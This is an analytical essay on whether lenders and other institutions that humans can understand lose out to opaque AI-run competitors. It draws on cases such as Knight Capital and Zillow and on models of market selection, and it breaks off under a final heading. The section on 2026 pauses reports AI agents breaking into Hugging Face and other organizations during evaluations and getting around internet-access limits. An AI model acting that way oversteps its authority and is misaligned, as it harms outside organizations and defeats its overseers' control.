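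Knight's engineers could have read every line of the code, since no opaque AI system was involved, but they didn't know which code was running where. Knight also lacked a complete written account of its controls, and the SEC found that staff had to correct the existing document before they could evaluate them. The institution was illegible even though its software was readable, and this contributed to the loss, especially to the disastrous repair.

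The SEC said, however, that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Staff could have used that control without ever having heard of the old program. Knight's loss is therefore better evidence for fairly simple checks and an off switch than for deep understanding.

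An alarm can alert people to a failure, but they have to understand it to see where else it could happen. In an earlier mistake, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Did Zillow misunderstand its model?

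Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the value of its unsold houses by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. Zillow Group later reported that the division had lost $881 million before tax in 2021. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of predicting house prices.

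Investors who sued Zillow allege that it overrode its pricing algorithm, rather than trusting one it didn't understand. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's 2022 order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, they claim that Zillow had fallen behind its target for buying houses and launched "Project Ketchup" to catch up. They allege that it raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8%, well above the prices that its algorithm and its own pricing analysts suggested. The same court's 2024 order describes increases of up to 7%.

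According to the 2024 order, Zillow had overpaid for nearly 18,000 houses and faced a write-down of up to $569 million, or about $32,000 a house. It planned to sell about 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. At that price, an extra 4% to 7% is $16,000 to $28,000 a house, so the increases could explain much of the loss if Zillow applied them to most of the houses.

No court has decided whether the investors are right. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the judge has scheduled the trial for September 2027.

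If the investors are right, Zillow lost money by overruling its model. If Barton is right, nobody could forecast prices accurately enough, and a readable model might have done no better. Neither account makes opacity the main cause. However, according to the 2022 order, Zillow had started making initial offers in some markets without a pricing expert. Such experts might have noticed a leaking roof, but they probably would not have foreseen that price growth was about to slow across the country.

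Understanding would still have helped locate the fault. If Zillow paid 6% more for a house than its algorithm suggested and then sold it at a loss, the loss is weak evidence of a flaw in the algorithm. An analyst who saw only the purchase and sale prices might have spent months improving a model whose prices managers had overruled.

### Toyota lets workers stop the line

Toyota did well by making faults visible. A worker who notices a problem on the assembly line can pull a cord to call a team leader. If they can't fix the problem before the car is due to leave that part of the line, the line stops. Stopping is expensive, but it lets people examine the defect where it arose, while the person who saw it is still there. Toyota also kept few spare parts on hand, so a bad batch would interrupt work quickly instead of sitting unnoticed in a warehouse.

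In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a factory in Fremont, California, that General Motors had closed two years earlier, with largely the same workers. *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993), Paul Adler's study of the factory, reports that by the end of 1986 it was more than twice as productive as the old General Motors plant. Workers had gained the right to stop the line, but their training, job security and supply of parts had also changed, so the comparison can't show how much that right contributed. It does show that a factory can let its workers interrupt production and still compete very well.

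Toyota's workers had the authority to act on what they noticed, while Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The lender could copy Toyota's cord by letting any officer suspend approvals that rely on a suspicious data source until someone has explained the problem, though bad loans are much harder to spot than badly fitting car doors.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

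OpenAI had to stop work in 2026 after its agents acted outside their authority. Between July 11 and 13, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

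*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned such run on hold until August 28. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused most other work with its most capable models, including training and evaluation, after another agent got around limits on its internet access in September. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

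These pauses show how much a fault can disrupt a company that can't confine it to one part of its work. It is less clear that opacity caused the faults. The agents had access that they should not have had, and OpenAI took a week to connect them to the attack. Better understanding might have shortened the pauses, but there is no good estimate of how much. The shelved release also shows that behavioral tests can catch a fault before customers encounter it, even if nobody can explain the fault.

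OpenAI's rivals didn't necessarily benefit. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. If every leading company loses a few weeks, none gains on the others. To gain an advantage, a company would have to understand its agents well enough to keep working safely while its competitors stopped, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic managed this.

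### When would the lender break even?

With officers reviewing every application, legibility costs the lender $1.5 million a year, $1 million of it from the less accurate model. The expected saving from catching serious faults sooner is:

yearly saving = chance of a serious fault in a year × loss per month × months saved

If a fault has a 5% chance of occurring each year and costs $3 million a month, and understanding helps the lender find it ten months sooner, the lender saves an average of $1.5 million a year (0.05 × $3 million × 10), which equals the cost of legibility. The other rows in the table change one number at a time.

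| Chance per year | Loss per month | Months saved | Yearly saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 million | 10 | $1.5 million | $0 |
| 2% | $3 million | 10 | $0.6 million | −$0.9 million |
| 10% | $3 million | 10 | $3 million | +$1.5 million |
| 5% | $1 million | 10 | $0.5 million | −$1 million |
| 5% | $6 million | 10 | $3 million | +$1.5 million |
| 5% | $3 million | 2 | $0.3 million | −$1.2 million |
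| 5% | $3 million | 15 | $2.25 million | +$0.75 million |

The ten months are plausible because loans go bad slowly. At $5,000 per default, a loss of $3 million a month means 600 extra defaults. The model might start approving 600 bad borrowers a month in January, and the lender might not see the defaults until the end of the year. An officer who read the files could notice the problem in February. If the defaults all showed up at once, a simple alarm would go off within weeks, because the lender usually has only about 400, and understanding would save very little.

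The lender might get this benefit without reviewing every application. It makes about 8,300 decisions a month, so 600 bad approvals are about 7% of them. Under the cheaper review scheme, which costs $160,000 a year, officers examine 300 random files a year, or 25 a month. The first month's sample would have an 85% chance of containing at least one of the bad approvals, though an officer would still have to recognize it. Including the $1 million cost of the readable model's lower accuracy, the lender would break even if it found the fault about eight months sooner. If the readable model were as accurate as the opaque one, finding the fault one month sooner would almost be enough. The break-even point therefore depends much more on the model's accuracy than on the officers' salaries.

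False alarms would raise the cost. If officers wrongly stopped new lending for a week each year, the lender would make about 1,900 fewer loans and, at $200 a loan, lose $385,000. The expensive scheme would then have to find the fault almost 13 months sooner to pay for itself. False alarms are a real danger, since the staff at Tapestry confidently corrected mistakes that their formula had not made.

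The lender also can't know whether 5% is the right probability. Even if it is, the lender has a 60% chance of going ten years without a serious fault, so it can't tell from its own history whether the true figure is 2% or 10%. Smaller improvements are easier to observe. Rudin reports that the New York engineers' help with the data made her team's predictions more accurate overall. If similar corrections prevented 100 defaults a year, they would save the lender $0.5 million, enough to pay for the officers even if no serious fault ever occurred.

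All of these savings come from faults that cost the lender money. Suppose the faulty model instead refused 600 good applicants a month. At $200 each, the lender would lose $120,000 in yearly profit for every month the fault lasted. With the same 5% chance and the same ten months, finding the fault sooner would save it only $60,000 a year. The applicants might lose much more, especially if other lenders turned them down too, but their losses would not appear in the lender's accounts.

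## Do outsiders reward an institution that explains itself, or exploit it?

An applicant who learns why a lender refused her can get a wrong decision corrected, but her gain barely shows in the lender's accounts. Defenders of legibility argue that outsiders reward the lender indirectly. Customers may accept a slightly higher interest rate from a lender they understand, investors may lend to it at lower rates, and insurers may charge it less. Others worry that outsiders will exploit the explanations, because applicants can tailor their applications to the lender's scoring method and rivals can copy it.

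A small reward would be enough to cover the cost of legibility. If officers review every application, legibility costs the lender $1.5 million a year, or $15 per loan. Borrowers could cover that by paying 0.15 percentage points more interest.

### Two firms that can explain for free

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, use game theory to study a market in which customers do value explanations. An earlier version, *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2022), sets out the model in detail. Two firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as loans. Each decides how much to explain, then how good to make its product, and finally what to charge. A customer values a firm's product at

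value = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

V is what any such product is worth to the customer, q is this product's quality, θ is how much she cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is what she loses from a poor explanation. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full), so a lender that scores eight facts about an applicant might explain two of them or six. The kind of explanation also matters. One lender might tell her what would have to change, and another how she compares with the average applicant. In the model, these kinds are points on a line, where e is the kind the firm offers and x is the kind that suits her case. How much customers mind a bad fit is measured by t.

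A firm earns its price times its market share, minus βq², the cost of quality. Explaining costs nothing, because free software can do it.

If the two firms offer opposite kinds of explanation and both explain only partly, a customer whose case suits the first firm will pay a little extra to stay with it. As both explain more, the fit matters less, and at full explanation every customer is satisfied with either firm. With that difference gone, the firms have to compete on price. If their quality is equal, each can charge t(1 − ξ), which falls to zero at full explanation (ξ = 1).

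This is why partial explanation can arise without any regulation. When customers are divided mainly by the explanations they prefer, Mohammadi and colleagues find that both firms settle on the same level,

ξ = 1 − 1/(36βt)

which is always below 1. The firms hold back some explanation even though giving it would be free.

For example, if t is $750 and βt is 0.5, both lenders explain about 94% of each decision and charge each borrower about $42 above the cost of the loan, of which about $21 pays for quality. If a regulator required 100%, the $42 would disappear, neither lender could recover its spending on quality, and both would leave the market. Borrowers would then be worse off because nobody would lend to them. As long as the lenders stayed, borrowers would benefit from fuller explanation because they would understand more and pay less. If βt were below 4/9, both lenders could explain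 everything and still make a profit, because they would differ in quality instead.

The published version bases its conclusion only on what consumers gain from each policy. Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, reports that customers may prefer that one or both firms not explain everything, because this encourages the firms to offer better products. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore favour flexible rules over both full transparency and no regulation.

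The earlier version also shows when a firm can profit from explaining. If customers are divided mainly by how much they care about quality, they like the explanations, but prices and profits are the same at every level of explanation. If customers are divided mainly by the explanations they want, the firm with the better product can gain by being the only one to explain itself fully, because it raises its price and still wins customers. The firm with the worse product never gains by being the only one to explain itself.

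The model contains a trust premium, but it goes to a firm that already has the better product and whose rival doesn't match its explanations. The model can't show whether that premium would outweigh the disadvantages of legibility, because it assumes that explaining never makes decisions less accurate, and it leaves out gaming and copying.

The model also rewards providing explanations, which is much narrower than being legible. Explanations are free in the model because tools like LIME and SHAP can produce them for an opaque system. A lender that had delegated everything to such a system could therefore provide them too and collect the same premium, as long as customers could not tell whether the explanations were faithful.

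### Would customers pay?

Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues ran a series of surveys for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Respondents said they wanted explanations, especially for high-stakes decisions. But when they had to choose between a system they could understand and a more accurate one, they tended to prioritize accuracy, most strongly when the stakes were high. Respondents spent no money, so the surveys don't show what a borrower would pay, but they do suggest that a lender could lose customers by advertising a readable model if its rival could advertise a more accurate one.

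*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a related question, whether people treat a partner differently when they know an AI is deciding for that partner. The 2,905 participants played five standard games in pairs for real money. The games included dividing a sum of money and deciding whether to trust a stranger with it. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide on behalf of one player, who still received the winnings.

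Some players could choose separate responses to human and AI decisions. They trusted a human 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62% of the time, and also cooperated less with ChatGPT. The earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), estimated that this reduced the average expected payoff by 6%.

Other players could not find out whether their partner had delegated. They expected a good deal of delegation, yet they treated the unknown partner about as well as players elsewhere treated a known human. Their partners delegated slightly more, in 41% of cases compared with 38% when delegation was visible. (The earlier version gave 42%.)

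The rise of three percentage points is small, and it matters less for the lender than how people treated an unknown partner. People preferred dealing with a human when they could tell the difference, so a lender with loan officers might be able to charge for them. But when delegation was hidden, players gave everyone the benefit of the doubt. A rival that quietly replaced its officers would therefore keep its customers' trust without paying for officers, while one that announced the change might lose some of that trust. To charge for its officers, the lender would have to convince borrowers that it had them and that its rival did not.

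Written justifications may help people recognize an AI's decisions. Dvorak and colleagues asked 647 other people to identify which decisions the AI had made, and participants could do so only when they also saw the accompanying justifications. Newer models may write justifications that are harder to recognize as an AI's. The games are also only indirect evidence about explanations, because they lasted minutes and revealed who had made a decision but not how.

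### What investors pay for

Investors have more to gain than borrowers from reading carefully. Christian Leuz and Robert Verrecchia (2000), in *The Economic Consequences of Increased Disclosure*, studied large German companies in the late 1990s. German accounting rules required fairly little disclosure, but some companies had switched to international or American standards that required much more. Shares in those companies had smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, and investors traded them more. Both suggest that investors worried less about trading with someone better informed, which should make it cheaper for a company to raise money. A third measure, the volatility of share prices, did not show the expected benefit.

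Leuz and Verrecchia did not measure the cost of capital directly. They also had to correct statistically for companies choosing whether to switch, since a company with good prospects has more reason to disclose its finances.

Amy Hutton, Alan Marcus and Hassan Tehranian found in *Opaque Financial Reports, R², and Crash Risk* (2009) that the share prices of opaque American companies were more likely to crash. They counted a company as opaque if its reported profits over three years had included large adjustments that the ordinary course of business did not explain. The usual explanation for the crashes is that managers can hold back bad news only until too much of it builds up, and then it comes out all at once. The link seemed to fade after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on company accounts.

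If the lender funds its $1 billion of loans with borrowed money, a saving of 0.15 percentage points on that debt would cover the whole $1.5 million. Such a saving is not implausible, but neither study shows that legibility would produce it. Both studies concern company accounts, and a lender can publish excellent accounts while nobody understands how it chooses borrowers. The pension fund considering buying $100 million of the lender's loans may be content with audited default rates, unless they come only from calm years.

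### Do insurers object to opacity?

In late 2025 three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related risks from companies' policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, added exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions are optional for insurers, according to Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026).

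If insurers were withdrawing cover because they could not see how AI systems reach decisions, a legible lender might stay insured while its rivals lost their cover. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports roughly that reason from one insurer, Mosaic, which called the outputs of large language models "a black box" and too unpredictable to underwrite. Mosaic sells cover for other software that uses AI, so it objects to large language models in particular.

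Most of the other stated reasons concern the number and size of claims. AIG told regulators that generative AI is a wide-ranging technology and that claims will probably increase. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* attributes the exclusions to a jump in lawsuits over issues from copyright to discrimination. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* adds that an employee's bad email reaches one customer, while a chatbot's bad answer may reach thousands. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon worries that many firms will make claims at once because they all rely on the same model. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, he told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims.

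A readable model would not remove these worries. If a line on the lender's page of points broke discrimination law, the lender would apply it to every applicant, as an opaque system would. Someone might find the mistake sooner, but an insurer would need evidence of that before cutting the premium.

Opacity may matter more once somebody makes a claim. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* predicts disputes over insurance coverage because the brokers, risk managers, claims handlers and judges involved cannot understand what happened inside an AI system. A lender whose records show which rule it applied and who approved it should find it easier to prove what its policy covers.

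Insurers that sell AI cover mostly judge systems by testing them. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla, a specialist insurer, looks for weaknesses in a model before insuring it and checks the client's risk management against international standards. It avoids some uses, including medical diagnostics. Munich Re covers losses from model errors up to $50 million, and Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often price such policies by simulating how often a system will make mistakes. An opaque model can pass a simulation as easily as a readable one. Armilla's check on management comes closer to rewarding a legible institution, because Armilla also assesses the people around the model.

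Insurers have also withdrawn less AI coverage than their filings suggest. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions, and Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* cautions that regulators can approve an exclusion that an insurer never uses. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reports that AI exclusions are not widespread in cyber insurance either.

Even if insurers stopped covering its rivals entirely, the lender would gain only a modest advantage. Liability insurance pays for claims by other people, such as refused applicants who allege discrimination, not for bad loans. If the risk of a $20 million claim is 1% a year, a rival without cover has an expected cost of $200,000 a year. The lender's net benefit from keeping its own cover would therefore be about $200,000 a year minus the premium, a small part of $1.5 million.

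### When applicants know the score

Borrowers who can see how a credit score works can try to raise it without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose the lender publishes its scoring sheet, which deducts points for credit card debt. The day before she applies, a borrower moves $3,000 from her card to a private loan that the lender can't see. Her score rises, but she still owes $3,000. If 1,000 such borrowers get loans and 15% default instead of 5%, the 100 extra defaults cost the lender $500,000, at $5,000 each.

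Cofone and Strandburg accept that borrowers game credit scores that lenders explain, but argue that this happens only under four conditions. The score must rely on an imperfect stand-in for what the lender wants to know, the disclosure must concern something borrowers can change, the change must be worth the effort or expense to them, and it must raise their score without making them more creditworthy.

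Most of what the lender might disclose fails at least one of these conditions. Applicants can't change their age or undo the payments they missed three years ago. They can't change the lender's goals or the data it used to build the score. They can pay off their cards, but then they have less debt and really are safer borrowers. The trick with the private loan meets all four conditions, so the lender might keep the exact points for card debt to itself, or ask for better evidence of what applicants owe. Complicated systems are often harder to game, because people can't tell which combination of changes would help. That gives opaque models an advantage, though possibly a small one.

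Officials sometimes cite the risk of gaming even when it is hard to see how anyone could game the system. New York City assigns children to schools partly by random lottery numbers, and it kept the process from parents partly for fear that they would game it. Gaming also happens without any disclosure. Uber drivers used online forums to work out how to exploit the company's software, and Uber had to keep closing the loopholes they found.

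In the mathematical model in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a firm can gain by revealing its algorithm, and the algorithm's predictions can become more accurate, although people respond strategically. This can happen even when the secret algorithm relied mainly on features that only correlate with what the firm wants and that people can change very easily.

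For example, suppose people who apply for loans on weekday mornings tend to repay better, and a lender secretly gives them points for it. Once the lender publishes the rule, everyone applies on weekday mornings, and the timing no longer helps predict repayment. An applicant who wants to stand out now has to do something that takes more effort, such as paying off a debt. If reliable borrowers find that easier than unreliable ones do, paying off debts may separate the two groups better than the time of application did. In a later dissertation, Wang (2024) concludes that firms should use transparency to encourage people to improve the things that matter.

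The applicants may not be better off, since they bear the expense of improving and the lender may expect more of everyone. The result also depends on real improvement, which the borrower's private loan was not. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, the work did not address competition. An applicant who pays off her debts because this lender told her to is a safer borrower for every other lender too, so a rival that explained nothing could offer her a lower rate.

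### What could a rival copy?

Disclosure could also let a competitor copy a good score instead of building its own. A single page of points is especially easy to copy, since a rival could type it into a spreadsheet in an afternoon. If the lender earned $1 million a year by using its score to choose better borrowers than other lenders, it might lose that advantage by publishing the score.

Cofone and Strandburg think firms claim secrecy protection too readily. Secrecy is supposed to let an innovator recover what it spent. But a lender collects repayment histories in the course of business, so its credit score may have cost little to develop, while competitors without those histories could hardly build the same one. Secrecy then protects the lender for much longer than it needs to recover its investment. Innovators can also recover their spending in other ways, such as through patents or a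 head start on competitors. When a government agency commissions a custom system, the contract already pays the developer for the work.

These are good reasons for the public not to defer to trade secrecy, but they don't show that a firm loses nothing by giving it up. If secrecy gives a lender more protection than it deserves, disclosure still takes away something valuable, and the lender's managers will count that as a loss. Cofone and Strandburg ask what is best for society, but the argument about competition depends on how disclosure affects the firm.

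It is uncertain how often explanations lead to copying. Researchers have shown that someone with enough of a model's inputs and outputs can sometimes reconstruct it, so keeping a model opaque does not fully protect it. Mohammadi and colleagues knew of no research showing that explanations had led to copying in practice, but a firm that copied a rival's score would have little reason to disclose it. American law already requires credit bureaus to tell consumers the key factors that lowered their scores, and lenders still use the scores.

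The lender's points are also fitted to its own customers. A score developed on salaried borrowers in one city might be poor at ranking self-employed borrowers in another. A rival that copied the page would know what the lender rewarded last year, but without the repayment histories behind it, it would have trouble telling which points to adjust when borrowers' circumstances changed.

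## Does competition remove institutions that pay for legibility?

The invented lender spends $1.5 million a year on legibility and may never recover all of it from borrowers, investors and insurers. The argument's fourth premise is that competition will then remove the lender or turn it into a cheaper kind of institution. But a firm can survive for a long time while earning a little less than its rivals, so the premise depends on how fast competition works.

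### Profits and survival

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) gave the classic account of how competition selects firms. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might wrongly credit them with foresight.

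An economist who knows where petrol is sold can predict where people will travel without asking them anything. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose every businessman says, correctly, that higher wages would not change how many people he employs. Firms that already used less labour would still have lower costs and a better chance of growing, so the average firm would come to use less labour. In the same way, cheap AI could make loan officers rare even if no lender dismissed any, because lenders that employed fewer of them would have a better chance of growing.

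*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes Milton Friedman's 1953 claim that natural selection helps to justify the assumption that firms maximize profit. Alchian had made the weaker claim that a firm only had to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. By Alchian's standard, the lender is safe as long as its rivals also employ officers or waste as much money on something else.

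Alchian also warned against inferring much from survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses that lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. A lender that has employed loan officers for a century may owe none of its survival to them, and an opaque lender that has done well for ten years may not have been through a recession.

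Selection works only if profitable firms grow, either by reinvesting their earnings or by attracting investors' money. Blume and Easley explain why both routes can fail. A firm's profits depend on prices, which change as its competitors grow or shrink. In earlier work, they found that these price changes can sometimes let inefficient firms drive out efficient ones. Investors can also misjudge firms. If enough of them overrate opaque lenders, those lenders will get cheap funding and grow whether or not they choose borrowers well.

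### Inefficient firms are common

Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated how much manufacturing plants produced from their labour and capital, and found large differences even within narrowly defined industries. If competition quickly removed inefficient firms, firms in the same industry would be about equally efficient. In the United States, a plant at the 75th percentile was 3.2 times as productive as one at the 25th. The ratio was 3.6 in China and 5.0 in India. They had to infer output from revenue, so these figures partly reflect the quality and variety of the products.

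They also compared revenue productivity, which is how much a plant earns for the labour and capital it uses. In their model, all plants in an industry would have the same revenue productivity if labour and capital could move freely to where they earn most. Revenue productivity at the 90th percentile of plants was 3.3 times that at the 10th in the United States, and about five times in China and India. A high figure may mean that expensive credit is holding a good plant back, or that the plant has a monopoly. A low one may mean that subsidies keep a poor plant open. State-owned plants in China had revenue productivity 41% below that of private domestic ones.

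Some of the spread is probably measurement error, as Hsieh and Klenow acknowledge. A single year's figures could also reflect temporary luck, but one of the main facts Klenow (2022) lists about these gaps is that much of the difference persists over time.

Managers also leave profitable changes untried. PEDL (2017), a research programme on private enterprise in poorer countries, describes a randomized trial in which manufacturing firms each received about $250,000 worth of consulting on practices they had not adopted on their own. A typical firm's profits rose by $325,000 in the first year, so the advice would have paid for itself in about nine months.

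Competition reduces the number of badly managed firms. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, found that poor management was more common where competition was weak and where family firms passed control to the eldest son. These two factors together accounted for about half of the long tail of badly managed firms. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2015), in *Management as a Technology?*, studied more than 10,000 firms in 30 countries. They attributed about a fifth of the differences in management between countries to how strongly better-managed firms gained market share. In a later version, they also found that management quality varies less among older firms than among younger ones, as one would expect if the worst firms improve or close.

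In an industry where one plant is three times as productive as another, a firm can spend a little extra on understanding its own operations and still survive. Competition may be tougher in online lending than in manufacturing, though, because borrowers can compare interest rates in minutes.

### The opposite prediction

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman thought that competition favoured something very like legibility. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they assumed that selection in modern societies favours organizations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. An organization can account for its actions, in their sense, if it can document how it used its resources and reconstruct the decisions and rules behind a particular outcome.

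Hannan and Freeman reasoned that organizations depend on investors, employees and customers, who want such accounts and are reluctant to commit themselves to an organization that can't say where the money went. They expected the pressure to be strongest where the risks are large, as in medicine, or where relationships last for years. A lender fits that description well. But Hannan and Freeman assumed this pressure existed in order to derive other results, and did not measure it.

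Their reasons apply only partly to firms run by AI. People need rules and files to behave consistently, but software can treat a million similar applications alike even if no one understands how it works. An opaque lender can also record every input and output, which is more than most loan officers write down, though it still can't reconstruct why it made a decision. But Hannan and Freeman required only that an organization's account be consistent and show that suitable rules existed, not that it be true. An opaque lender with a good explanation tool might meet that standard.

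Hannan and Freeman also argued that reliable, accountable organizations are slow to change because they have to do things the same way every day. This was an advantage in their theory, but it could be a serious handicap when AI models improve every few months and a legible lender needs a year to approve a new one.

Opaque organizations may have their own trouble with change. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) concluded from a formal theory that selection favours inertia more strongly when an organization's structure is opaque. Reorganizing is riskier when people can't foresee its consequences, so the survivors are mostly organizations that kept their structure. On this theory, a lender run by connected AI systems that nobody understands could do well for years and then fail when it replaces one of them.

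### How fast would opaque lenders take over?

Suppose all lenders reinvest their profits, and the capital of opaque lenders grows faster than that of legible ones by a fraction s each year. If legible lenders have capital L and opaque lenders have capital O, then after t years

L/O = (L₀/O₀) × e^(−st)

where L₀ and O₀ are the starting amounts. Legible lenders with 90% of the market have nine times as much capital as opaque ones. With 10% of the market, they have one-ninth as much. The ratio has to fall by a factor of 81, and the natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the change takes

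t = 4.39/s years

The lender's $1.5 million is only 0.15% of its $1 billion in loans. But what grows when a lender reinvests its profits is the owners' capital, and most of the money it lends is borrowed. If the owners have put in $100 million and the lender has borrowed the other $900 million, $1.5 million is 1.5% of their capital. (Bankers would call this ten-to-one leverage.)

| Yearly advantage of opaque lenders (s) | Years for legible lenders to fall from 90% to 10% of the market | Legible share after 20 years |
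|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 2,930 | 90% |
| 1.5% | 293 | 87% |
| 2% | 220 | 86% |
| 5% | 88 | 77% |
| 20% | 22 | 14% |

At 1.5%, opaque lenders would need almost three centuries to take over. If all lenders paid out half their profits as dividends, the advantage would halve and the process would take twice as long.

This assumes that legible lenders stay profitable. If competition pushed interest rates down until opaque lenders only broke even, the legible lender would lose $1.5 million a year. Its $100 million of capital would last about 67 years, though its creditors would probably stop funding it much sooner.

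Customers can also move faster than capital grows. If a tenth of the legible lenders' remaining customers left each year for a lower rate, the legible share would fall from 90% to 10% in about 21 years. The value of s could also rise over time if, as in Critch's story, the lender's business partners all came to expect answers within seconds.

### When opaque lenders fail together

Opaque lenders may also suffer rare disasters that legible ones avoid. Suppose each opaque lender has a 2% chance every year of losing 95% of its capital because of a fault that nobody noticed. In such a disaster, a lender with $100 million of capital would lose $95 million, equal to 19,000 extra defaults at $5,000 each.

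How much this holds back opaque lenders as a group depends on whether they fail independently. If 100 of them have $10 billion of capital between them and fail independently, about two fail each year and the group loses about $190 million, or 1.9%. With a 5% advantage, opaque lenders still gain 3.1% a year on legible ones, and grow from 10% to 90% of the market in about 140 years.

Now suppose they all use the same model, or models trained on the same calm years. In most years nothing goes wrong. About once in 50 years they all fail at once, and $10 billion becomes $500 million. The average loss is still 1.9% a year, but the group has to grow twentyfold to recover. Spread over 50 years, that requires growth of 6.0% a year:

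0.02 × ln(0.05) = −0.060

A 5% advantage is no longer enough for opaque lenders, so legible lenders win in the long run. Each opaque lender is no riskier than before, but they now tend to fail together. When failures are independent, the lenders that avoid them keep growing and make up for those that don't.

The same arithmetic applies to gambling. Someone who stakes everything on one favourable bet after another has the highest average winnings, but will almost certainly end up with nothing. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule instead stakes the amount that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. Blume and Easley report that selection among investors similarly favours those whose share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate. They also cite Dutta and Radner's finding that the firms most likely to survive are not the ones that maximize expected profit.

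Legible lenders might have to wait a long time for this victory. If 50 years passed without a disaster, a 5% disadvantage would cut the ratio of their capital to opaque lenders' capital to 8% of its starting value, and their market share from 90% to 42%. A disaster at that point would raise their share to 94%. But there is a 13% chance that no disaster happens for a century, which would leave them with less than 6% of the market. To expand after a disaster, they would also need to have kept enough trained officers.

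With these numbers, correlated failure changes which lenders win only if the opaque lenders' advantage is between 1.9% and 6.0%. The lender's figure of 1.5% is too small for opaque lenders to win even if they fail separately. That result is fragile because it assumes that legible lenders never have such disasters, and lenders staffed by human loan officers failed together in 2008. If understanding only halved the risk, the range would be about 1% to 3%, which includes the lender's 1.5%, so legible lenders would win only if failures were correlated.

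### Owners do not bear the whole loss

An opaque lender can be worth owning even if it loses money on average. Suppose opacity earns a lender an extra $5 million a year, and the lender has a 2% chance each year of a disaster that would cost it $300 million. The expected loss is $6 million a year, $1 million more than the extra earnings. But because the owners have limited liability, they can lose only the $100 million they invested, and creditors lose the other $200 million. The owners' share of the expected loss is only $2 million a year, which leaves them $3 million ahead on average.

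Creditors could prevent this by charging for the risk. Another $4 million a year in interest, or about 0.44 percentage points on $900 million of debt, would compensate them and eliminate the owners' gain. But the creditors would have to know that the risk was 2%, which is hard to estimate when nobody can follow the lender's decisions. They might also expect the government to repay them, and so not charge for the risk.

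Governments find it easier to let one lender fail than all of them at once, so correlated failure is the kind most likely to end in a bailout, which removes much of the penalty for it. If a rescue left opaque lenders with half their capital instead of 5%, disasters would reduce their long-run growth by 1.4% a year instead of 6.0%, and an advantage of 5% would then be enough for them to win. An opaque lender that expected such a rescue would have a reason to use the same model as everyone else. Legible lenders that lost ground by 1.5% a year would be unlikely to be rescued, because there would be no single day when they were obviously in trouble.

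Investors can undo the effect of a disaster too. The calculation of long-run growth applies to money that stays in opaque lenders, but an investor who keeps 2% of her savings in them loses less than 2% of her savings when they collapse, and she can invest in the next group of opaque lenders the following week. A disaster gives legible lenders a lasting advantage only if it makes investors unwilling to do that or regulators unwilling to let them.

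### Copying is faster than growth

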